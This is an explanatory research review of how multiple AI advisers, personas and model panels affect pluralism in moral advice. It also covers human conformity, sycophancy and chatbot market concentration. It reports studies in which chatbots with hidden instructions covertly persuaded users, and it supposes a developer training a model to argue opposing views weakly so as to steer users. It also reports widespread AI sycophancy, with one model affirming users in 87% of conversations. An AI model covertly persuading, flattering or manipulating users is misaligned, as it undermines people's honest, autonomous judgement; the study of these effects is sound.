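An answer's total score depends heavily on the weight given to each theory. For example, the researchers scored the answer that family obligations outweigh responsibilities to strangers at 0.4 for deontology, 0.1 for utilitarianism and 0.9 for virtue ethics. Its total is 0.47 with equal weights, but 0.77 for someone who is 80% confident in virtue ethics and divides the rest equally between the other two.

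Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the scoring step. They showed Claude, ChatGPT and Google's Bard 40 scored examples, then had each model score 20 more answers separately under the three theories. For comparison, the same models gave each answer a single score without seeing any examples. The table shows the total squared difference from the human scores.

| Model | Three scores, with examples | One score, without examples |
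|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.98 | 4.60 |
| Bard | 3.39 | 12.23 |
| ChatGPT | 3.78 | 10.6 |

The error fell by an average of 57% across the three models, but this is little evidence of a parliament's value. The parliament had the benefit of examples, and a single score can't match three different human scores. Even so, the best possible single score for each answer, the average of the three human scores, would have had a total error of about 2.8, lower than that of any of the parliaments. The examples may therefore explain much of the improvement. The human scores were also the researchers' own standard, and the test covered only 20 answers.

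The experiment didn't test whether the delegates would reach good compromises or represent their theories fairly. If one model plays every part, the utilitarian delegate is that model's idea of a utilitarian. An international body might use such a parliament to compare the total view in population ethics with critical-level views. If the model argued badly for one of them, the vote could be biased even though the procedure looked fair.

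### Small models attached to a large one

*Modular Pluralism* (2024) gets its viewpoints from extra training instead of instructions. The researchers started with one small model from Mistral and trained six versions of it on different text: news and social media posts from the left, centre and right. When a user asks a question, each small model writes a comment. A large model then uses the comments in one of three ways, which correspond to Sorensen and colleagues' three goals:

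- To present a range of views, it combines all six comments into one answer. The daughter might read arguments about duty, independence and the cost of care together.
- To answer from a chosen viewpoint, it picks the comment that fits best. If she asks for a religious conservative's view, it bases its reply on that comment alone.
- To match a population, it reads each comment separately and estimates the probability of each possible answer. The system then averages these estimates, weighted by each community's share of the population. For example, if a community with 60% of the population leads to a 0.7 probability of "stay" and one with 40% leads to 0.2, the result is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.5.

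Human judges usually found ChatGPT's answers more pluralistic with the six small models than when the researchers simply told it to reflect diverse values. That instruction often produced a stiff "on one hand, on the other" reply. Even with the six models, ChatGPT's answers covered only 29% of the values in a reference list. Adding models trained on text about the cultures of different continents raised this to 38%.

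The large model also has much control over the result. On average, across several large models, the final answer reflected only 51% of the comments, and 34% of its sentences contained something that no small model had supplied. The researchers found no significant political bias in which comments survived, but a large model that gave little weight to family duty might still drop the comment that mentioned it. A user could avoid this by reading the six comments directly. However, all six small models began as the same Mistral model and may still share whatever the extra training didn't change.

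### The dispute over an artificial hivemind

What these methods can achieve depends partly on how repetitive a single model is and whether other models are any different. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had each of 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each, with fairly high randomness. The requests, such as to write a motto or a metaphor about time, were based on what real users had asked chatbots. Software scored the answers' similarity, with 1 for identical meaning and values near 0 for unrelated texts.

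When one model answered the same request several times, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were almost as alike, with average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, for example, used several of the same phrases to advertise iPhone cases. A set of 1,250 metaphors about time seemed to form two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may not produce real diversity.

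Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed answers from 43 of the original models and collected new ones from 15 others, most of them more recent. Three methods of grouping the metaphors generally found many more than two clusters, so "two clusters" was the wrong description. The answers were still heavily concentrated on one idea, though. When an AI labelled what each metaphor compared time to, 90% of the original answers mentioned a river, 3% mentioned weaving, and the rest were spread over many other images. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

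Their second objection is that the baseline was too low. Jiang and colleagues compared their results only with the similarity between answers to different requests, which is about 0.11. Two answers about time will easily exceed that because they share a subject and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70–0.72, and 20–32% of them exceeded 0.8.

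A real effect remained under this stricter comparison. In the original data, 61% of pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for answers with different ideas. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* acknowledges that its reference point isn't a matched baseline.

Schaeffer and colleagues also disputed the conclusion that developers need to fix the problem in training. They tried five new wordings of the metaphor request, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. With the poet persona, a measure of how many independent ways the answers varied rose from 44 to 120. But the number of distinct ideas, as labelled by an AI, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. The most common idea made up a smaller share of the answers the AI could classify,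 but the AI could classify fewer of them. A persona might similarly give the daughter fresher wording without many new considerations.

Neither paper settles whether models are more repetitive than people, because neither has a usable set of human answers to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot but suspected that AI had written most of the submissions. It is also unclear how well the similarity scores measure differences in ideas, or whether the more varied answers were good. Much of this evidence comes from creative writing, and a person weighing a moral question may need a missing argument more than a reader needs a second metaphor.

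### One model many times, or many models

*Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison more directly, using 15 fictional psychotherapy cases with several reasonable readings. On average, 16 models from ten families produced as much diversity as 1.69 completely unrelated readings, and one model asked repeatedly produced as much as 1.43. These figures measure variety in meaning, whereas the effective number of advisers depends on shared errors.

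The baseline problem affects these numbers too. If 16 answers all expressed different ideas but had a similarity of 0.72, about what Schaeffer and colleagues found for such answers, the same formula would give only 3.6. The comparison is rough because Vega-Barbas and colleagues used different software and longer texts, but it suggests that 1.69 shouldn't be judged against a maximum of 16. The models differed consistently in how far they departed from the others, though within a narrow range.

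Each model also had to choose one or more of ten schools of therapy for its reading, such as cognitive-behavioural or psychodynamic. The average was 1.70 when the models' choices were most varied and 1.64 when they were least varied. Naming a different school apparently did little to change the reading, which is a bad sign for personas that differ mainly in name.

Russo and colleagues ran the closest test on moral questions, comparing AI verdicts on Reddit dilemmas with people's. The table gives the average gap between the two, in percentage points, at two temperature settings.

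| Source of the answers | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1, asked repeatedly | 29 | 23 |
| Personas with an age and gender | 34 | 29 |
| Personas with an age, gender and political leaning | 33 | 27 |
| Ten models together | 29 | 22 |

Raising the temperature brought o1 six points closer to people's answers, and mixing it with nine other models brought it only one point closer than that. The personas did worse than o1 without a persona. A mixed panel was therefore only slightly better than the best single model, although a user who didn't know which model was best might still prefer the panel.

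Choosing models from different developers can help more when there is a correct answer. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), panels of three models assessed how AI agents handled risk. The two most accurate panels each combined models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and they beat panels with two models from one developer. But the test had only 243 examples, and other researchers have found that models from different developers often make the same mistakes.

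### Personas and the people they imitate

A persona is most useful if it resembles the people it represents. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models the age, sex, education and other details of real survey respondents and had the models predict those people's answers. They compared the models with a lookup table that returned the most common answer among similar people.

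No model beat the table. On American social attitudes, the best models tied with it at about 59% correct. On a survey of values in 63 countries, the table was right 39% of the time, compared with 17–25% for models that had to pick a single answer.

The models also exaggerated the differences between groups. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but explained up to 67% among simulated ones. For attitudes to gender roles, the figures were about 10% and 60–69%. More capable models stereotyped at least as much as the smallest one. If the daughter asks for a conservative's opinion, she may get a caricature insisting that she stay, even though many real conservatives would tell her to go.

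The models were much better at estimating how opinion divides overall. When Chen and colleagues asked them for the probability of each answer instead of a single choice, the combined results for Americans were close to the real distribution. Someone who wants to know how people would judge a dilemma may therefore do better by asking the model for percentages than by asking it to play a hundred different people.

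Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, also found no clear overall benefit from personas. They compared two open models with American survey data in more than 70,000 cases. Personas hardly changed the results on most questions, but they made the answers much less accurate on a few questions and for some underrepresented groups.

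Personas may be least effective on contested moral questions, where advice most needs them. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that personas are more effective when people largely agree than when opinions diverge. *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics* (2026) cites research in which personas strongly affected how models answered surveys about themselves but had little effect on how they labelled outside material. A model playing a traditionalist might therefore express great respect for family duty and still judge the daughter's case much as it would without the persona.

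Some models also stay in character more reliably than others. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, had 15 models answer a questionnaire about moral concerns while playing various personas. How consistently a model answered as the same persona varied more than tenfold between models, and model family explained almost all of this variation. The models differed far less in how much their answers changed from one persona to another.

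### Whether personas can reveal a model's own lean

Personas are fairly good at widening the range of arguments a user sees, but they can fail to reveal a bias in the model behind them. Suppose a fair traditionalist would give the daughter's duty a weight of 80 out of 100 and a fair liberal would give it 40. If the model understates duty by 15 points whatever character it plays, she will hear 65 and 25. The two characters still disagree by 40 points, so the range looks as wide as it should.

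More generally, let a fair version of persona k give the answer vₖ, and let model m add a lean of bₘ. The difference between two personas on one model is

(v₁ + b₁) − (v₂ + b₁) = v₁ − v₂

The lean cancels out. If the daughter instead asks two developers' models to play the same persona, the difference is b₁ − b₂. She can then tell that the models lean differently, but not which one is at fault, and she learns nothing if both lean the same way. The comparison also works only if both models understand the persona the same way. The 100 rephrased prompts in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* couldn't reveal a lean either, since they all went to one model.

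But a model's lean may not show in every character it plays. A chatbot that normally barely mentions family duty may argue for it very well when told to speak for the father. The daughter can then compare this with its usual answer and see what was missing, without consulting a second developer's model. She has to think of asking for the father's side, though, which is hard if she doesn't know what is missing.

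People can also detect some biases by changing the question. *OMIT the Action* (2026) tests for omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by action more harshly than the same harm caused by inaction. It presents each case once as an action and once as an omission, then compares the model's answers. The researchers used personas based on philosophical theories to find contested cases, but measured the bias without them. The daughter could similarly ask whether it would be wrong to leave and, in a separate conversation, whether it would be wrong not to stay. Like other consistency checks, this would not detect a model that always undervalued duty.

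The best evidence that one model can correct its own lean comes from a second experiment by Russo and colleagues. They collected the values that people mentioned when judging each type of dilemma and drew random profiles from them. A profile for the daughter's question might give 50% of the weight to responsibility, 30% to care and 20% to honesty. The model then judged the dilemma once for each human answer the researchers wanted to match, using a new profile each time.

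The average gap between people and the AI fell to 8 percentage points, from 22 with the ten-model panel. On the most divided dilemmas, it fell from 31 to 5. The ten values the models mentioned most also fell from 81.6% to 51.3% of all mentions. Broader profiles based on the six categories of moral foundations theory brought no improvement. Well-designed instructions can therefore help more than adding nine other models, at least when the goal is to match a population.

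This experiment shows that a lean can be corrected from outside, since the information about what the model was neglecting came from thousands of human comments. The profiles came from the same collection of comments used to score the results, so the method might do less well on unfamiliar kinds of dilemma. A user without such data wouldn't know which values to add.

Another developer's model is also an outside source, but it is useful only if it differs in the right way. If every leading model undervalues loyalty, the daughter may learn more from one model given her relatives' actual reasons than from five models without them. The case for separate developers is strongest when a developer might be steering users on purpose. Such a developer could train its model to play opposing characters slightly badly, giving the traditionalist weak arguments and an unpleasant manner, and the daughter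 would still think she had heard both sides.

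## What people do with advice from several AIs

A panel of advisers with different views won't protect people who follow whichever one flatters them, or who stop thinking once the advisers agree. Most experiments on AI advice gave each participant one chatbot, but a few used panels.

### How far one adviser can move people

In the bridge version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, showed 1,269 people an answer that ChatGPT had given in December 2022, either for or against pushing him. When the answer included an argument, 70% of those advised to push said pushing was right, compared with 27% of those advised not to. Without the argument, the figures were 77% and 23%. People followed a bare verdict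 as readily as a reasoned one, and Krügel and colleagues suspect that people facing a dilemma welcome any way out of it. Later versions of ChatGPT stopped taking sides on this problem, so the experiment is mainly useful as evidence about people.

Giving reasons did make answers more persuasive in a Russian experiment with 165 people. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) told some participants that an AI was answering the same moral dilemmas aloud just before them, but a researcher was playing recordings in a robotic voice. On 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the recordings gave answers that most people like the participants would reject. Answers with a sentence or two of philosophical justification influenced people more than answers alone, and about as much as six actors on a video call who all gave the same answer. People may accept one unexplained answer but become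 suspicious after several odd ones.

A chatbot can also change a moral judgement that someone has already made. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 53 young adults in Hong Kong used a nine-point scale to rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to argue for leniency if they had rated the act above 5 and for strictness if they had rated it below 5. They discussed four other acts with a second chatbot that did not try to change their moral views.

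When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 immediately afterwards and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings of the other acts barely changed. But the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people answer twice. Teng and colleagues report that extra checks ruled out this drift as the explanation. They also say that participants didn't notice the influence, but their evidence is indirect, since it is only that people found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing.

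Open persuasion by AI can be very effective. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI was more persuasive than elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. In daily life, though, few people talk to a chatbot that is trying to change their mind on a set topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion hidden in ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

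Researchers built their own chatbot service and had American voters use it for four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of the voters to three groups for another eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot argued against the user's existing view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

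Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The covert effect was smaller partly because the subject seldom came up. About 40% of the people with the covert chatbot never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the service. But if the persuasion had no effect on those people, it moved the others by only about 0.06 standard deviations (0.034 / 0.6), so a passing remark is also much less persuasive than a conversation on the subject.

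This is less reassuring about moral advice than about chatbots that slip politics into chats about holidays, because someone who asks for moral advice raises the subject herself. A smaller test by Velez and colleagues comes closer to her situation. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed either to present it favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 of that remained three weeks later. If a chatbot slants its answer to the woman with the frail father, the effect on her might be roughly this large, though moral convictions could be harder to move than opinions about social media.

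### When the whole panel agrees

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment with several AI advisers. The experiment had 348 participants in Japan, 260 of them in the main test. Each made 50 predictions of one kind: whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see a partner again. They gave a first answer, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and could then change their answer.

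The advisers were decision trees, simple programs that sort cases through a series of questions. Tsuchiya and Baba picked trees that were each right on exactly 70% of the cases and used GPT-4o to put their reasoning into sentences. This setup was very different from moral advice because the predictions had right answers and participants could not argue with the advisers.

Participants' first answers were right 64% of the time on average. On the income task, final answers were right 70.6% of the time with one adviser and 73.7% with three. On the dating task, typical accuracy rose from 64% with one adviser to 68% with three. Accuracy did not clearly improve on the reoffending task. Panels of five were not reliably better than a single adviser on any task, but with about 30 people in each group, a modest benefit would have been hard to detect. In a further test, giving three advisers human faces,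 names and a chatty tone made no detectable difference to accuracy or to how often people followed the advice.

Agreement within the panel mattered more than the panel's size. The table covers cases where a participant's first answer differed from the advice, or from the majority's advice if the panel was split.

| | One adviser | Three that agreed | Three with one dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Switched to correct advice** | | | |
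| Income | 59% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 36% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 42% | 59% | 37% |
| **Kept a correct answer against wrong advice** | | | |
| Income | 49% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 73% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 56% | 32% | 65% |

When all three advisers were wrong, most people who had started with the right answer gave it up. A single dissenter made them much more likely to keep it. But a dissenter also made people ignore good advice more often, so they became more independent but no better at telling good advice from bad. Their confidence rose after unanimous advice and fell when the advisers disagreed.

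Panels of five showed a similar pattern. In the reoffending task, people who disagreed with the majority switched 67% of the time when the panel was unanimous, 38% when one adviser dissented, and 21% when the panel split three to two. In the dating task, the figures were 65%, 42% and 28%. In the income task, one dissenter made no statistically clear difference. Final answers were more accurate than first answers when the panel split four to one, but not when it split three to two. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the lack of improvement to confusion from too much conflicting information, which some participants complained of. Another possible reason is that the cases that divided the panels were hard, so a narrow majority's advice was of little use.

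The whole comparison is limited because the researchers didn't randomize when the advisers agreed. The trees agreed more often on clear-cut cases, so people may have followed unanimous advice partly because the cases looked clearer. The figures for resisting wrong unanimous advice also come from few cases per person, since the trees were usually right when they all agreed.

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by changing the number of advisers but not what they say. Song, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, had about 30 people talk to one chatbot, about 30 talk to three and about 30 talk to five. The topics were whether to allow self-driving cars on the roads and whether violent video games make young people violent. The chatbots agreed with each participant on one topic and disagreed on the other. Everyone heard the same scripted arguments, which either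 came from one chatbot or were divided among several.

When the chatbots disagreed with them, people who had talked to three moved 0.51 points towards the chatbots' view on a six-point scale, while people who had talked to one moved 0.16 points away from it. Of the individual topics, only video games showed a clear difference. Five chatbots didn't persuade people significantly more than one, and Song and colleagues suggest that so much unanimous opposition felt like bullying and made people hold on to their views. When the chatbots agreed with them, people's views became more extreme after talking to five than after talking to three.

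With only 30 people in each group, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.72 standard deviations, twice the effect of the open conversation about basic income. An experiment this small will miss most realistic effects and tend to overestimate those it finds. The result for three chatbots should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

Participants' accounts suggest why the number of chatbots might matter. They didn't find the arguments more accurate when more chatbots made them, but they felt more pressure to agree. One person out of 31 mentioned such pressure after talking to a single chatbot, compared with six of about 30 after talking to five. One participant compared the five to a high school clique, "kinda like mean girls but with AI". A host in the chat also announced when the other chatbots all agreed, which probably added to the feeling of being left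 out.

Someone who asks three chatbots in separate browser tabs is unlikely to feel left out by them, but she may treat their agreement as evidence, as some participants in the prediction tasks did. One participant said that a repeated view "seemed more correct". The temptation could be even stronger for someone who believes that three rival companies reached the same conclusion independently.

A panel whose members agree because they are alike may therefore steer people harder than any one of them would alone. The table allows a rough calculation. Take people whose first answer about income was right. One wrong adviser led 51% of them astray, a wrong unanimous panel 79%, and a panel with a wrong majority and one dissenter 40%. If a panel with a wrong majority is unanimous a fraction u of the time, it misleads fewer people than the single adviser only when

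0.79u + 0.40(1 − u) < 0.51

so u must be below about 28%. The same sum gives 27% for dating and 6% for reoffending. By comparison, the five leading models that Madur tested gave the same verdict on 79 of 100 moral scenarios.

We can't infer the exact threshold for moral advice from predictions about strangers' incomes. A panel is still wrong less often than a single adviser if its members make different mistakes. This advantage shrinks as their mistakes overlap more, but unanimity still makes their advice more persuasive.

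### Hearing the other side

If agreement is risky, a user might look for an adviser that disagrees. In another experiment by Song, Song, Yang and colleagues (*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, 2026), 83 students discussed whether economic growth helps protect the environment. Each talked to one chatbot, which always opposed the student's view, always supported it, or gave an argument on each side.

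After the conversation, 59% of those with the opposing chatbot had changed their stance, compared with 31% of those with the balanced one and 33% of those with the supportive one. Only the difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots was statistically clear. Persuasion probably wasn't the cause of much of the movement, since a third of people changed their stance after talking to the supportive chatbot, which agreed with everything they said. The researchers also counted a move from a clear view to an unclear one as a change.

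If the figures are roughly right, opposing advice unsettles people more than balanced advice does. Someone who relies on a second adviser to expose what the first left out would therefore probably do better with one that argues the opposite case than with one that summarises both sides. But an adviser that always argues against the user is no more reliable than one that always agrees, and it will talk some people out of good answers.

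Participants also trusted the opposing chatbot less, even though they often described its reasoning as stronger. The conversation also affected how they treated a person who disagreed with them in a later discussion. Those who had talked to the supportive chatbot expressed agreement in 49% of their replies, compared with 31% for those who had talked to the opposing one.

Unlike people in research on AI debate, none of these participants heard two chatbots argue with each other. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that human judges corrected their judgements after two AI debaters defended opposite statements, one true and one false, for three short turns each. This supports the hope that a rival adviser can expose a falsehood, at least when one side of the dispute is false and the rival is instructed to argue against it. Ordinary chatbots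 have no such instructions, and if they share a moral outlook, they may both take the same side.

The researchers had both debaters write at the same time because earlier work had found that judges can favour whoever speaks second. The same bias could affect someone who consults one chatbot after another. If she pastes the first answer into the second chatbot and asks what is wrong with it, she may get useful criticism, but the first chatbot doesn't get to reply.

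When two advisers give different numbers, people seem to blend them. Liu and Sinchaisri had 69 people forecast figures for a city. After seeing recommendations from two AIs, participants gave about a third of the weight to their own first estimate and the rest to the two AIs. Blending would partly cancel out opposite biases in the advisers, even if nobody detected them.

The same habit makes people predictable, and the adviser in that model exploits this. The researchers tested a simple policy in which one adviser shifted its figure to offset the other's known error, and participants' final forecasts became more accurate on average. In some rounds, people had to take an extra step to get the second AI's advice, and some never tried while others tried and failed.

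### Choosing the adviser that agrees

People who hear several advisers can still settle on the most pleasant one. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people discussed a personal matter with three unlabelled chatbots in random order. One was sycophantic, meaning it affirmed whatever they thought, another presented several perspectives without taking sides, and the third questioned their views. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance.

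People who chose the sycophantic chatbot mostly said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say its advice was the most objective. Many users may therefore know the difference between comfort and good advice but still prefer comfort, at least when choosing which chatbot to keep talking to. In a separate three-week experiment with 1,364 people, those with a sycophantic chatbot felt more understood and were more willing to act on its advice than those with a neutral or challenging one.

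Users may not leave an adviser that steers them. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites evidence that users give higher ratings to conversations with a moderate to high potential to draw them towards false beliefs or actions against their own values. In an experiment by Maier, Wong and colleagues, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), the more an adviser agreed with people, the less manipulative they thought it was. The correlation was about −0.4 for both AI and human advisers. If people take agreement as a sign of honesty, competition for users could reward flattery and drive out the advisers whose disagreement makes a panel useful.

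Switching to another developer's AI may not help, because sycophancy is widespread. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested eleven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba and found them more sycophantic than people. Much of its human data came from Reddit, where users expect an argument, so the comparison may exaggerate the gap. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that in all 30 tasks it studied, an ordinary chatbot was more likely to agree with participants than to disagree.

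Maier and colleagues made a fairer comparison by having people ask either ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant for advice on the same decision, which was how to divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity if they won. The AI affirmed the person's inclination in 87% of conversations, and human advisers did so in 47%. People nevertheless rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing.

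The AI's advice made no detectable difference to how much people gave. They gave £25.80 on average after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. This is probably because the AI mostly suggested something close to what people already had in mind. When the researchers put the decision to the model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. But in conversation it suggested about £37 on average, almost the same as the human advisers did.

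A model's answers to a questionnaire may therefore be a poor guide to the advice its users hear. Two models with quite different moral views could give the daughter the same advice if both follow the way she words her question. If she writes that she feels trapped, each may tell her to leave, and she would think she had two independent opinions when both reflected her own mood. She could test for this by asking again as if she were leaning towards staying.

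People don't always want an adviser that reaches their own conclusion, however. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values and then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday or prepare for a work presentation. Three AI advisers replied to each dilemma:

- One recommended the option that fitted the person's values and gave reasons that appealed to those values.
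- Another recommended the same option for reasons that appealed to a competing value.
- The remaining one appealed to the person's values but recommended the opposite option.

When participants picked an adviser to ask, they chose the one with shared values and the opposite recommendation 40% of the time, and each of the other two about 30% of the time. This is encouraging because it suggests that people will listen to an unwelcome conclusion if the adviser shares their values. Someone devoted to her father might ignore a chatbot that talks about self-fulfilment but listen to one that says a career abroad would pay for better care for him.

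There are two reasons for caution. Park and colleagues inferred which option a person favoured from the values questionnaire, so some people may have chosen the "opposite" adviser because they agreed with it. And nobody could choose an adviser that differed from them in both values and conclusion, the kind most likely to raise something they had never considered. A manipulator could also use the result. An adviser that wants the daughter to leave would evidently do better to talk about her father's welfare.

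Preferences changed when participants imagined giving the advisers new tasks. The adviser that matched them on both values and decision became more popular. The share who wanted no adviser also rose, from 12% when they would consult one to 38% when one would act on their behalf.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have given people moral advice from several developers' models and measured the effect on their conclusions. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* calls the effect of varied chatbot characters on users understudied. The closest experiment is *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which used models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. But each participant talked to only one model, the topics were the minimum wage and college tuition for immigrants, and on each issue every model was told to argue for the same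 side.

An experiment to fill the gap could work like this:

1. Participants read a dilemma like the daughter's, rate from 0 to 100 how strongly she should stay, and list what matters in the case.
2. Researchers assign them at random to talk to nobody, to one chatbot, to the same chatbot three times, to the same chatbot three times under the names of three developers, or to chatbots that really come from three developers.
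3. One developer's chatbot has hidden instructions to favour staying for half of the participants and going for the other half. In the groups that use only that chatbot, every conversation is slanted. In the mixed group, one of the three is.
4. Participants rate the dilemma again and list what matters. A few weeks later, they read the best case for each side and give a final rating.

Researchers would know which way they had pushed people, so they could measure how far each group moved in that direction without knowing the right answer. Since the push goes each way equally often, the models' own leanings would cancel out. Comparing the honestly labelled repeats with the falsely labelled ones would show how much believing that advisers are independent sways people. Comparing the falsely labelled repeats with the real mixture would show what other developers' models add.

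If all the developers shared a moral leaning, it would not show up in the ratings. The lists of what matters could reveal part of it if people who talked to any chatbot mentioned promises or gratitude less often than people who talked to nobody. The final rating would test whether people still endorse their conclusion after hearing the arguments presented fairly.

Researchers could start looking for suitable dilemmas in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), which collected verdicts from GPT, Claude and Gemini models on 1,000 everyday cases. The models gave noticeably different mixes of verdicts. An experiment should include cases on which current models disagree and cases on which they agree, because a panel may protect people when the models disagree but mislead them when they agree.

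An experiment to test whether a mixed panel weakens a slanted chatbot's influence would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, researchers need about 16/d² people in each. If a slanted chatbot moves people by 0.168 standard deviations, as in the test on social media, and a mixed panel halves that, the difference is 0.084 and each group needs more than 2,200 people. Adjusting for people's first ratings would reduce that number, but it would still be far higher than the 30 per group in the panel experiments so far.

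One more group should be free to choose which chatbots to consult and when to stop, because people outside a laboratory may stop at the first answer they like. The researchers would decide how many conversations everyone else had.

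## Who supplies the advice, and how many advisers people use

Outside experiments, people choose how many chatbots to consult, and most seem to rely on one, usually ChatGPT. Analysts disagree about how dominant ChatGPT is because some count users and others count visits or time spent.

### ChatGPT's share by different measures

At the end of May 2026, ChatGPT had 46.4% of AI assistant users (more than 1.1 billion a month), Gemini had 27.7% (662 million) and Claude had 10.3% (245 million). No other assistant reached 5%. These figures come from the analytics company Sensor Tower, which counts unique users across apps and the web, and were reported in Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026).

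Another company, Similarweb, estimates visits to websites. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) uses these estimates to compare seven large assistants. In October, ChatGPT had 56.6% of their combined visits, followed by Gemini with 24.7%, Claude with 11.7% and DeepSeek with 3.5%.

Counts of website visits leave out phone app use. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) describes an estimate that adds app sessions to web visits for six chatbots. ChatGPT had more than 81% of the total in September, and no rival reached 10%. ChatGPT had 61 billion sessions that month, of which about 6 billion were website visits, so roughly nine in ten took place in the app. People tend to open phone apps often and briefly, so counting sessions favours the chatbot with the most habitual phone users.

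ChatGPT's users also spend longer with it. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (2026) gives about 215 minutes per user per month for ChatGPT, 120 for Claude and 100 for Gemini. Multiplying these figures by the May user numbers gives ChatGPT about 71% of the total time people spend with the three.

Some published chatbot "market shares" probably don't measure use. Statcounter's figure for ChatGPT fell from 80.48% in September to 51.58% in October, while ChatGPT's share of web visits fell by less than a percentage point. Momentic thinks Statcounter tracks how often chatbots send people to other websites.

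### How concentrated the market is

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. They square each company's percentage market share and add up the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among ten companies scores 1,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

Sensor Tower's three largest shares give

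46.4² + 27.7² + 10.3² = 2,153 + 767 + 106 = 3,026

The smaller assistants could add at most about 75 points to the index, since each has less than 5%. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score, which here is about 3.3.

| Measure, 2026 | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users worldwide, end of May | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% | 3,026 to 3,100 |
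| Web visits worldwide, October | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% | 3,968 |
| Web visits in the US, October | 62.9% | 16.5% | 14.8% | 4,458 |
| Web and app sessions worldwide, September | over 81% | under 10% | under 10% | over 6,600 |

The market is highly concentrated by every measure, but the index is rough because people can use several chatbots. Dividing each chatbot's monthly users by its share gives about 2.4 billion every time, so Sensor Tower seems to have added up the users of all the chatbots. Someone who uses three chatbots would then be counted three times.

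This matters a lot for moral steering. Suppose ten people in one town use ChatGPT and five of them also use Gemini. In another town, ten people use only ChatGPT and five others use only Gemini. If we add up each service's users, ChatGPT has two thirds of the total in both towns, and the index is 5,556 in both. But half the people in the first town have a second adviser, while nobody in the other town does.

 

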